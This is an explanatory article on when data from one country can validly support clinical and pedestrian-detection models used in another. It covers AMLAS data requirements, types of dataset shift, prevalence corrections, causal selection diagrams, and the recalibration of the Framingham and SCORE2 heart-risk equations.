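# Using clinical and perception models across borders: when data from one country is valid in another

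## What it means for data to be relevant to a country

A machine-learning model learns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of death or complications, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians in camera images. Good examples are expensive to collect, so developers often build a model on data from one country (the source country) and use it in another (the target country). The two countries may differ in patients' age and health, rules for admission and treatment, makes of scanner, or the appearance of streets and road signs. Any of these differences can make the model less accurate in the target country. The people who rely on it may not notice, because its wrong answers look like its right ones.

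*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure, developed at the University of York, for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough to use. It briefly covers the relevance of data to a country in two examples. The first is a prognosis system, which predicts how a patient's illness will turn out. If its developers gathered their data in US hospitals and want to use the system in the UK, they should state how demographics, policies and equipment vary between the countries, and how that affects the validity of the data. The second is a pedestrian detector for European roads. Its images should include the types of road furniture (such as signs, signals, crossings and bollards) found in the countries where the vehicle will drive.

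### Training, testing and the place of use

Both systems use supervised learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the guidance, describes it as follows. Developers collect training data as pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is the correct answer, or label. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, and they search for a function h that comes close to f. In the pedestrian case, x is a camera frame, which holds more than six million numbers at ordinary HD resolution, and y marks a box around each person. In the hospital case, x might hold a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and y might record whether the patient survived. Training adjusts h in many small steps to reduce a measure of its error. The model's output is what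 the trained h returns for a new x, such as labelled boxes or a probability of death.

A flexible enough model can reproduce its training examples and still fail on everything else, so developers hold back test data that they don't use in training. Hawkins and colleagues call for three separate sets: development data to build the model, internal test data to compare candidate models, and verification data that stay hidden from the developers and include realistic cases chosen to make the model fail.

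This arrangement does not test how a model will perform in another country if all three sets come from the same hospitals or streets. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all come from one statistical distribution, which is known as the closed-world assumption. Without that assumption, a good test score shows only how the model performs on new patients from the same hospitals, not on future patients in general.

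Engineers who build driving systems specify the places, roads, weather and times of day for which they designed the system. This specification is called the operational design domain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) describes a simulated emergency brake with a deliberately small domain: single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues apply the same idea to medicine by describing the system's environment, which for a cancer-screening system includes the clinical pathway around it.

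Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume a vehicle's safety guarantees still hold once it leaves its domain. In their example, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a vehicle developed for the European market. They distinguish this from gaps inside the domain. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it, or the developers' training settings may prevent the model from recognising a sign even though the training data included it. More European images would help with the rare sign, but for the Chinese sign the developers would have to redraw the domain and collect data that match it.

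### Four properties of a data set

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing evidence that machine learning is safe, names four properties that a data set should have, and AMLAS adopts them.

Data are relevant if they overlap with the behaviour that the developers want in the intended place of use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a data set containing only German road signs, which would not be relevant to a system meant for UK roads. Data are complete if the samples cover the range of conditions there, including combinations of conditions. A set of animal pictures would be incomplete if one species always appeared against the same kind of background, because a model could learn the background instead of the animal. Balance concerns only the make-up of the data set itself, such as whether each type of sign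 has a similar number of images. Accuracy concerns sensors, measurement and labels. Labelling can be difficult, and Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

The relevance of a data set depends on where it is used. Suppose a team photographed every German road sign in every kind of weather, took the same number of pictures of each and labelled all of them correctly. The data set would be balanced, accurate and complete for Germany, but it would lack any sign that exists only in Britain, so it could be much less relevant there.

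Ashmore and colleagues treat relevance as a matter of validation and the other three properties as matters of verification. In engineering, verification means checking a product against its written requirements, and validation means checking that it serves the people who will use it. Their only stated reason is that relevance relates to real-world behaviour, but the distinction makes practical sense. Once someone has listed the signs, weather conditions and lighting levels that matter, an analyst can count images against the list and re-check a sample of the labels at a desk. But the analyst needs to know British roads to judge whether the list describes them.

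Like relevance, completeness depends on the place of use, and Ashmore and colleagues list measuring it there as an unsolved problem. Hawkins and colleagues group the checks on all four properties under "data validation". Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for the repeated scoring of a model during training, so a model with good validation results may never have been tested on data from outside the hospital where it was developed.

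Relevance differs from representativeness, which is whether the people, objects and conditions of the target setting appear in the data often enough. Ten photographs of British signs among fifty thousand German ones would be relevant to Britain but hardly representative of it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. They classify this as a matter of balance, a term that overlaps with representativeness. Definitions also vary. Paterson and colleagues define relevance as the extent to which data are representative of the operating environment, while *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists nine properties that include representativeness but not relevance. Regulators have their own legal definitions.

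### What AMLAS requires of developers

AMLAS is a procedure for producing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for German roads therefore does not cover British roads, even if the software is identical. The third of AMLAS's six stages deals with data.

Developers begin by writing data requirements, including how closely the data must match the setting where the model will run. For a system that reads X-rays in UK hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring each image to be representative of those from the types of machine used there, which excludes distortions specific to machines used elsewhere. Developers must justify the requirements in a separate report. They then collect, clean and extend the data, and log their decisions. They may reuse existing data, but should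 explain in the log how that data transfers to the new setting and what they are assuming about its relevance.

The next step is validation, in which the developers must consider the gap between their samples and the real environment and justify any discrepancy between the data and the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of JAAD, an open collection of pedestrian images. It has extensive labels and a wide range of poses but a limited range of crossing types, so a developer who relies on it may have to explain why it suits the intended deployment. Researchers have since audited a pedestrian data set against UK requirements in detail. The results of validation and the earlier steps go into the safety case as evidence for the claim that the data are sufficient.

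Hawkins and colleagues reserve the word "shall" for required elements, and use notes and examples only to clarify. They use "shall" for the duties to write relevance requirements, keep the log, consider the gap and justify discrepancies. The sentence on American hospital data is an example, and the one on European road furniture is a note. An assessor who read the guidance strictly could therefore require a developer to examine the gap between the two health systems, but not to use the three headings of demographics, policies and equipment.

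Paterson and colleagues describe a case much like the German road-sign example. Their imagined vehicle will drive in the UK, but the images come from Germany. One requirement is that every sign in the images be one found on UK roads, and the remedy is to find and remove any that are not. Missing British signs would have to be found through another requirement, for equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code. The first requirement covers only signs, so the German roads and verges around them stay in the images. One would have to test whether this matters for a detector, and the case, which is only an illustration, includes no such test.

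The safety case by Borg and colleagues, which fully applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector, has seven relevance requirements. For example, every image must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint, in the format of the car's own camera, and any pedestrian must be of a type that may appear in the domain. Each requirement is a yes-or-no condition on a single image. These conditions were easy to meet because the domain was a simulation and, unlike a real country, had a catalogue of the figures that could appear. In that catalogue, all the road workers were men and all the children were boys.

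### Stating a difference and measuring its effect

The differences between American and British hospitals are at least well documented. *Comparison of medical admissions to intensive care units* (Wunsch, Angus and colleagues, 2011) covers 172,785 admissions to 137 American and 160 British units between 2002 and 2004, when the US had seven times as many intensive care beds per head. In the US, 58.0% of patients came straight from the emergency room, against 33.4% in the UK, where patients had also spent longer in hospital beforehand. The American patients were older and less severely ill, according to a summary of the study in the review *Frailty assessment in critically ill older adults*. These figures are two decades old, and a developer today would need newer ones. But they illustrate how admission policies affect the data, since American data would include many patients whom a British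 hospital might have kept on an ordinary ward. Hawkins and colleagues warn that predictions of death among Covid-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria.

A developer could put all of this in a paragraph and satisfy the example in the guidance, but a doctor in Leeds could not tell from it whether a predicted 20% risk of death should be 15% or 35%. Under AMLAS, the justification can rest on expert judgement alone. AMLAS has no formula for turning a stated difference into an expected error, and no threshold beyond which foreign data become unacceptable.

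A later stage of the procedure does measure performance. Developers have to run the finished model on verification data, which Paterson and colleagues require to be relevant to the operating environment. If those data came from British hospitals, the results would show the effect of training on American patients, whatever anyone had written about demographics. But Paterson and colleagues do not specify how much of the verification data must be local. If a developer takes them from the same foreign source as the training data and justifies the choice in words, the test cannot reveal the problem.

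A published safety study can leave out the question of relevance. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Most of the team worked in London, but *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the training data covered 17,083 patients from a database of six teaching-hospital intensive care units in Boston. Festor and colleagues defined four dangerous dosing scenarios and retrained the program with penalties for them. The new version chose a dangerous option at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, 12% fewer than the 21,489 by the clinicians who had treated the patients. The team left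 out the data stage of AMLAS and referred readers to the program's original publication for balance, accuracy and completeness, but did not mention relevance. They presented the program as a proof of concept that needed further assessment in clinical use, so the omission is not a serious fault, but the 12% reduction is a result for Boston patients.

Aviation has taken a more quantitative approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to show that their test data are sufficiently complete and representative of the whole operational design domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) includes a step in which developers define target distributions for the operating conditions, then quantify how well the data set matches them to find under-represented conditions. A similar comparison between American and British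 patients would be possible for any trait that both countries record. But it would measure only how different the two data sets are, and a large difference in a trait that hardly affects the outcome may do less harm than a small difference in a trait that determines it. Four years after the first version of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective as an open question.

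## Four ways a change of country can break a model

To tell harmless differences between countries from harmful ones, statisticians ask which part of the relationship between the inputs x and the outcome y has changed. Let P(x) stand for how often each input occurs, and P(y) for how often each outcome occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given an input, such as the risk of death for a 70-year-old with low blood pressure. P(x|y) runs the other way, and describes how common that age and blood pressure are among the patients who died. The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular outcome splits into these parts in two ways:

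P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x) = P(x|y) × P(y)

A prognosis model estimates P(y|x) in the source country. Whether it still works in the target country depends on which of the four quantities differ there.

### The four shifts

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a model predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from a patient's age and diabetes. In a country where diabetes is more common, more patients will be at high risk, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may run the same risk in both places. Similarly, a pedestrian detector from a dry country will receive more images of people under umbrellas in a wet one, but the correct label for those people is the same. Either model can still fail, because it may have learned little about inputs that were rare in the source country and nothing about inputs that never occurred there.

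Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease may be rarer or more common, but the people who have it look the same. Rapid antigen tests for Covid-19 come close to this. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, a meta-analysis, gives their sensitivity (the share of infected people whom the test flags) as 75.1% in high-income countries and 76.6% in low- and middle-income ones. Their specificity (the share of uninfected people whom the test clears) was 98.6% and 97.1%. The difference was not significant, but the interval for the poorer countries ran from 93.7% to 98.7%, so false alarms could be several times as common there. A road example is a system that distinguishes cyclists from pedestrians and is then used in a country with many more cyclists, who look much like those at home.

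Under concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input means something different in another country. Doctors estimate the cancer risk of a lung nodule, a small spot on a scan, with models such as those from the Mayo Clinic and Brock University. *Comparison of Brock University, Mayo Clinic and Herder models for pretest probability* notes that the data behind the best-known models came from developed countries, while the main difficulty in poorer countries is telling cancer from infection. Where tuberculosis is common, a spot that would suggest cancer elsewhere may come from an infection. A model that predicts whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out faces a similar problem, because the same posture and gap in traffic can lead to different behaviour depending on whether drivers usually stop. Labelling rules can have a similar effect, for example if annotators in one country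 count a person walking astride a bicycle as a pedestrian and annotators in another do not.

P(y|x) also changes under label shift, because patients with the same symptoms are less likely to have a disease where it is rarer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed a popular taxonomy that separates label shift from concept shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates its definition of concept shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, or a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. People also use the term more loosely for any change in P(y|x) that a new base rate does not explain.

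Measurement shift occurs when the patient or scene is the same but the record of it differs. Two scanners can produce different images of the same lung, and two cameras can show the same street with different colours and sharpness. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts scanner differences as covariate shift because they alter P(x). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) treats them separately as "acquisition shift" by including the patient's true anatomy as an unobserved variable. The distinction is useful because the patients have not changed, and more data on similar patients from the old scanner would not help.

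Moving a model to another country usually causes several shifts at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a skin-disease classifier trained on images taken with consumer digital cameras in American clinics and externally tested on images from a remote dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. The cameras, demographics, disease rates and seasons all differed.

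The lung models show how hard it is to separate the causes afterwards. *Prediction Model for Lung Cancer in High-Risk Nodules Being Considered for Resection* compares them with a new Chinese model by the c-statistic, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The Mayo model scored 0.644, the Brock model 0.683 and the Chinese model 0.876. But the Chinese model also used blood markers, and all the patients had nodules suspicious enough for surgery, which makes ranking harder for models built on a wider range of patients. Cancer was also much rarer in the Mayo and Brock data (23.2% and 5.5%) than among these surgical candidates, so the foreign models could underestimate these patients' risk even in a country with more infections.

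### What a lower prevalence does to a prediction

Label shift has the simplest arithmetic. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients in each country. The disease affects 10% of patients in the source country and 2% in the target country.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source country (10% ill) | Target country (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 16 |
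| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 47% | 14% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls from 47% to 14% even though the model responds to ill and healthy people exactly as before. Missed cases also fall, from 20 to 4, so a flagging threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms in the source country may be a poor choice in the target country.

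The same reasoning corrects an individual prediction. Bayes' rule in terms of odds (the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy) is:

odds of illness given x = [P(x|ill) ÷ P(x|healthy)] × prior odds of illness

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common the findings x are among ill people as among healthy ones. Under pure label shift it stays the same and only the prior odds change, from 10:90 to 2:98, so the predicted odds are multiplied by (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.184. A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.429, which become 0.079, a risk of about 7.3%.

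Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the model still ranks patients in the same order, but a fixed threshold no longer corresponds to the same true risk. A doctor who wants to treat patients at a true risk of 20% would have to use a threshold of about 58% on the uncorrected predictions.

### When the correction is wrong

The correction assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in both countries. For the patient above it was 0.429 ÷ (10/90), or about 3.9. Suppose a local infection makes the same findings twice as common among people without the disease. The ratio halves, and the patient's true risk is 3.8%, about half the corrected figure. If instead patients with the disease reach hospital later, when the findings are twice as common among them, the ratio doubles and the true risk is 13.6%.

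The correction does most harm under covariate shift. The disease may be rarer in the target country only because its people are younger, while a patient of a given age with given readings runs the same risk as before. The original prediction of 30% is then still correct, but P(x|y) has changed because the ages of both the ill and the healthy have changed. A developer who saw the lower prevalence and applied the formula would replace the correct 30% with 7.3%.

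Sensitivity and specificity do vary in practice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of serological rk-39 test for visceral Leishmaniasis*, a meta-analysis of a blood test for a parasitic disease, sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across studies and specificity from 0.28 to 1.00. The lowest specificity has a wide interval, 0.10 to 0.53, so chance explains some of the spread, but even 0.53 is far below 1.00. A developer with enough local outcome data can fit the correction to it instead of deriving the correction from prevalence alone.

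### What unlabelled local data can show

Outcomes take time and money to collect. A hospital has to wait to see which patients survive, and annotators have to draw boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of frames. Unlabelled data, meaning inputs without outcomes, is much cheaper to collect.

| Shift | What unlabelled local inputs show | What still needs local outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The change in P(x) | Checking that P(y\|x) is the same |
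| Label | A change in the mix of inputs, and so in the model's outputs | Checking that P(x\|y) is the same |
| Concept | Nothing, if P(x) is the same | Noticing the shift at all |
| Measurement | Often a change in image or laboratory values | Finding out how much accuracy the model loses |

The model in the worked example flagged 170 of 1,000 patients in the source country. Suppose it flags 114 of 1,000 in the target country, where nobody yet knows who is ill. If only the prevalence p has changed, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.114, and p is 2%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of outcomes with a method that treats the model as a black box. The method requires that every outcome in the target country also occurs in the training data, and that the model separates the outcomes well enough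 for the equations to have a single solution. They later learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

But covariate shift could also explain the 114 flags. If the flag depends on risk factors such as age and smoking, the target country may have fewer people at risk. In that case 47% of flagged patients are still ill, as are 2.4% of the others, so about 75 people per 1,000 are ill instead of 20. The number of flags is not enough to tell which explanation is true, and a doctor deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know whether the patient's chance of being ill is 47% or 14%.

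Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the source country and of all the inputs in the target country is not enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in the target country. That also requires an assumption strong enough to fix P(y|x) there. If one assumes covariate shift, one can estimate accuracy by weighting each source case by how much more common its input is in the target country. If one assumes label shift, the weight is how much more common its outcome is. In their example of two overlapping bell curves, the two weightings give different error rates for every classifier. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise concludes, under its own assumptions, that data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts.

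Concept shift can be even harder to detect. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) includes an example in which the source and target differ only in how the cases are labelled, so no amount of unlabelled target data helps a learner choose the right rule. Measurement shift can be mistaken for prevalence shift, because a new scanner and a new disease rate may change a model's outputs in similar ways. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that classifies shifts in medical images as changes in prevalence, changes in the images, or both, but the method has no category for concept shift.

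Some methods for estimating a model's error rate abroad from unlabelled data work well in benchmarks. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of home cases below it equals the model's error rate at home. The share of foreign cases below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate abroad. Across several image and text data sets, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also prove that the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and it would probably fail for a model that is confidently wrong about tuberculosis scars.

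### A limit on the error abroad

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error of a classifier in a new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow, the limit is:

error in target ≤ error in source + ½d + λ

An ordinary test measures the error in the source country. The divergence d measures how much the inputs' distribution differs between the two countries, counting only differences that models of the chosen type can detect. Any two such models will disagree on some share of the cases in each country, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair of models. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, because comparing two models' answers doesn't require knowing the right answer. Ben-David and colleagues approximated d by training another classifier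 to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of the type could achieve. The proof compares the developer's model with this best joint model. In the target country, the developer's model has an error of at most the joint model's error plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. That share differs from the share in the source country by at most ½d. In the source country, the two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their errors.

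To calculate λ, a developer would need correct labels for cases in the target country, to measure how often the joint model is wrong there. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target data to estimate this accurately would have no need to adapt a source model. λ can also account for all of the error abroad. If the inputs are identical in both countries but every label is reversed, the divergence is zero, and a source model that makes no errors at home is wrong about every case abroad. λ is then 1, because any model that is right about a case in one country is wrong about it in the other.

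Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews and treated λ as negligible. Reviews of books and kitchen goods use very different words, so a classifier trained on one kind can miss important clues in the other. But a single classifier that counted positive words for a review and negative words against it would probably work for both. For lung nodules, we can't assume in advance that one model would work equally well in countries with a lot of tuberculosis and in countries with little. Even for the reviews, the formula did not give usable numbers, since the estimated distance for two of the product types was already well above one half, but it did predict which sources would work better for the target. The limit also covers only whether classifications are right or wrong, so at a prevalence of 2%, a useless model that declares everybody healthy has an error of just 2%.

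Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns that λ should not be ignored, though it is usually assumed to be small, and that methods that make source and target inputs look alike can change it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(y|x) is ill-defined when some inputs occur in only one of the two settings, and proposes a better-behaved measure with an estimator for finite samples. The result of Garg and colleagues implies that any such estimate for a new country needs either local outcomes or an assumption in their place.

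### Selection diagrams

If an assumption is unavoidable, it helps to write it down in a form others can criticise. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a square node pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A variable has no square if its mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. Rules for manipulating the graph then show which findings carry over and which quantities must be measured again.

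In the simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. The square, which marks where the cities differ, points only at age, so the effect within each age group carries over. The researchers need only New York's age distribution to re-weight the groups.

The effect of a change in the mix of patients also depends on whether the model's inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) compares the two cases. In prognosis, the inputs (age, cholesterol) cause the outcome, so a change in the mix changes the distribution of the inputs (covariate shift). A well-calibrated model, whose predicted risks match the observed frequencies, then stays calibrated, but its ability to rank patients can rise or fall.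 In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a change in the mix changes the disease rate (label shift). The model then ranks patients as well as before but is no longer calibrated.

Van Amsterdam tested the claim about ranking on 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart-disease models. The change in ranking ability between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models, and there were no data to test the claim about calibration.

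A graph for a model that predicts death in intensive care might look like this, with ■ for a difference between the countries:

```
■ admission rules → severity ─────────────────→ death
                        │                         ↑
                        └──→ ventilation ─────────┘
                                  ↑
                         ■ treatment policy
```

Severity affects the risk of death both directly and through the decision to ventilate the patient. The countries have different admission rules and ventilation policies. No square in the diagram points at death, so the risk of death for a given severity and ventilation status is the same in both countries.

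Suppose 30% of severely ill patients in the source country die if ventilated and 60% if not, and doctors ventilate 90% of them. A model given only severity will predict a 33% risk of death for these patients. In a target country where doctors ventilate half of such patients, the risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60%, or 45%. Under the graph's assumptions, the developer can correct the model by counting how often local doctors ventilate severe cases, which takes far less time than collecting data on deaths. To forecast its total number of deaths, the hospital must also remeasure the proportion of severe cases among admissions.

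The method relies on an assumed graph, which may be wrong. For example, doctors in the source country may have withheld ventilation mainly from frail patients, while the records do not mention frailty. The 60% figure would then partly reflect frailty, and would be too high for a country where patients go without ventilation because ventilators are scarce. The graph would need a node for frailty, and the simple correction would no longer work.

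Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe a similar problem in diagnosis. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, and the records omit smoking, so a lung-cancer model learns to treat aspirin as a sign of smoking. The strength of this association depends on each hospital's prescribing policy. They calculate the prediction as if someone had assigned the aspirin directly. The model then still accounts for aspirin relieving chest pain but no longer treats it as a sign of smoking. But this too relies on someone who knows the field to draw a graph.

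Data from the two places may not reveal a mistake in the causal graph. In a variant of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the researchers record language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers score differently because they are older, the trial result needs re-weighting. If they are the same age but acquire language skills earlier, the result carries over unchanged. The recorded data fit the graphs for both cases equally well.

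Pearl and Bareinboim accept that the necessary knowledge may be only partly available, but argue that the graph at least makes clear what one would need to know. If a cautious developer put a square on every variable, nothing would carry over and the model would have to be rebuilt from local data. The most important assumption in the intensive-care graph is that death has no square. To test it, the hospital would have to compare local deaths with the model's predictions for patients of the same severity and treatment.

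## Baseline risk and population mix in clinical prediction models

Heart disease provides the best records for testing such assumptions. Doctors have used American risk equations in other countries for decades, and researchers have followed thousands of people for ten years to compare the predictions with what happened. Most of these equations are regressions with about half a dozen inputs, but larger machine-learning models that output a probability can fail in the same way.

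### Discrimination and calibration

A risk model should predict higher risks for patients who will have the outcome than for those who won't (discrimination), and its predicted risks should match how often the outcome occurs (calibration). Suppose a model sorts 300 patients into three groups of 100, with predicted ten-year heart attack risks of 10%, 20% and 40%.

| Predicted risk | Heart attacks per 100, source country | Heart attacks per 100, target country |
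|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 |
| c-statistic | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The model predicts 70 heart attacks in the target country, but only 35 occur. The c-statistic hardly changes, because patients in the higher-risk groups still have heart attacks more often than patients in the lower-risk ones. But a doctor who prescribes preventive drugs at a predicted risk of 15% or more would treat the middle group, whose true risk is 10%.

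The form of the equations explains how a model can keep its ranking and lose its calibration. Many of them calculate risk as:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp[β₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + β₂(x₂ − x̄₂) + …]

Here x₁, x₂, … are the patient's age, blood pressure and other risk factors, and x̄₁, x̄₂, … are their population averages. Each β measures how strongly a factor raises the risk. S₀ is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of the disease for ten years, so it sets the baseline risk. For a patient whose exponential term equals 2, the risk is 9.8% if S₀ is 0.95 and 4.0% if S₀ is 0.98. Replacing S₀ changes every patient's risk but not their ranking. S₀ reflects the effects of everything the equation omits, such as diet and medical care, and these often differ more between countries than the effect of smoking on the heart does.

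Predictions can also be too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. To detect this, statisticians fit a new regression with the model's score as its only input. The score's coefficient is called the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the spread of the predictions is right, and a lower slope means that they are too extreme. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted too many deaths among Covid-19 inpatients and whose predictions were also too extreme. Across 24 cohorts from 16 countries, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted, and its calibration slope was 0.50. Its c-statistic was a respectable 0.77. For a new setting, the 95% prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the c-statistic and 23 to 189 for deaths per 100 predicted.

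### The Framingham equations in China and Britain

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a town in Massachusetts since 1948. Its equations predict coronary heart disease from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, and doctors in many countries adopted them.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2004), in *Predictive Value for the Chinese Population of the Framingham CHD Risk Assessment Tool*, tested the Framingham equations on 30,121 Chinese adults aged 35 to 64. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Chinese men had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.0% of the Framingham men, according to the review *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea*. For women, the figures were 0.6% and 2.8%. Among the tenth of men at highest predicted risk, the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate was 3%. But the equations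 still ranked people by risk fairly well, with c-statistics of 0.705 for men and 0.742 for women, according to *Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia*.

The risk factors raised risk by similar proportions in both countries, so Liu and colleagues could keep the American β values and insert the Chinese baseline risk and average risk factor levels. The predictions then came much closer to the observed rates. In *An appraisal of the calibrated Framingham equation for Chinese*, Chan, Wun and colleagues (2004) found some weaknesses in the corrected equation when they considered it for Hong Kong. The Chinese study had lost 35% of its participants before the end. When Chan and colleagues rebuilt the equation for women, it gave those over 52 a higher risk than men of the same age, which they suspected was an error. They also pointed out that risk factor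 levels in Hong Kong lay between those of the two cohorts, so the American equation probably overestimated risk there and the Chinese one probably underestimated it.

Britain resembles the United States much more closely, but the equations overestimated risk there too. Brindle, Emberson and colleagues (2003), in *Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men*, applied them to 6,643 men from 24 towns who had joined a study in 1978–80. Over ten years, the equations predicted 270 coronary deaths and 1,062 fatal or non-fatal coronary events, but 183 deaths and 677 events occurred. The ratio of predicted to observed events was about the same at every level of risk, so Brindle and colleagues divided each man's predicted risk by that ratio, 1.47 for deaths and 1.57 for all events. This removed most of the error, although they calculated and tested the correction on the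 same men.

English guidelines at the time recommended treatment at a ten-year risk of 30% or more. The original equation put 444 men above that threshold, with an average predicted risk of 36%, but only 24% of them had a coronary event. After the correction, only 0.5% of the men were above the threshold, and they had 12 of the 677 events. A health service that corrected the predictions would also have needed to reconsider the 30% threshold, because keeping it would have meant treating hardly anybody.

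The overestimate was largest in the south of England, the Midlands and Wales, where heart disease was less common than in Scotland and the north. The predictions closely matched the observed rate in the placebo group of a Scottish drug trial that recruited high-risk men. The gap in time also contributed, as coronary death rates in England and Wales in 1980 were 30% lower than American rates in 1970. Brindle and colleagues suggest better treatment of the later British group as one reason. A model's overestimates can also grow over time within the same country. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001 against an observed 4.1%, and by 2011 it predicted 7.6% against 2.8%.

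### SCORE2 and Europe's four risk regions

The European Society of Cardiology recommends SCORE2, a model with a built-in regional correction. The SCORE2 working group (2021) estimated the model's β values from different data than its baseline risks (*SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*).

The working group first estimated how strongly age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol raise the risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, separately for men and women. It used data on 677,684 people from 45 cohorts in 13 countries, who had 30,121 such events. It then sorted countries by the World Health Organization's figures for cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age and sex.

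| Risk region | Cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 100 | UK, France, Spain |
| Moderate | 100 to under 150 | Germany, Italy, Sweden |
| High | 150 to under 300 | Poland, Czech Republic, Turkey |
| Very high | 300 or more | Russia, Romania, Egypt |

Most countries count deaths reliably but have no national count of non-fatal heart attacks and strokes. The working group therefore used registries and cohorts covering 10.8 million people to calculate how many events occur for each cardiovascular death, by age, sex and region. It multiplied regional death rates by these ratios to get regional event rates. Finally, it set each region's baseline so that the predicted risk for a person with average local risk factors would equal the average local risk.

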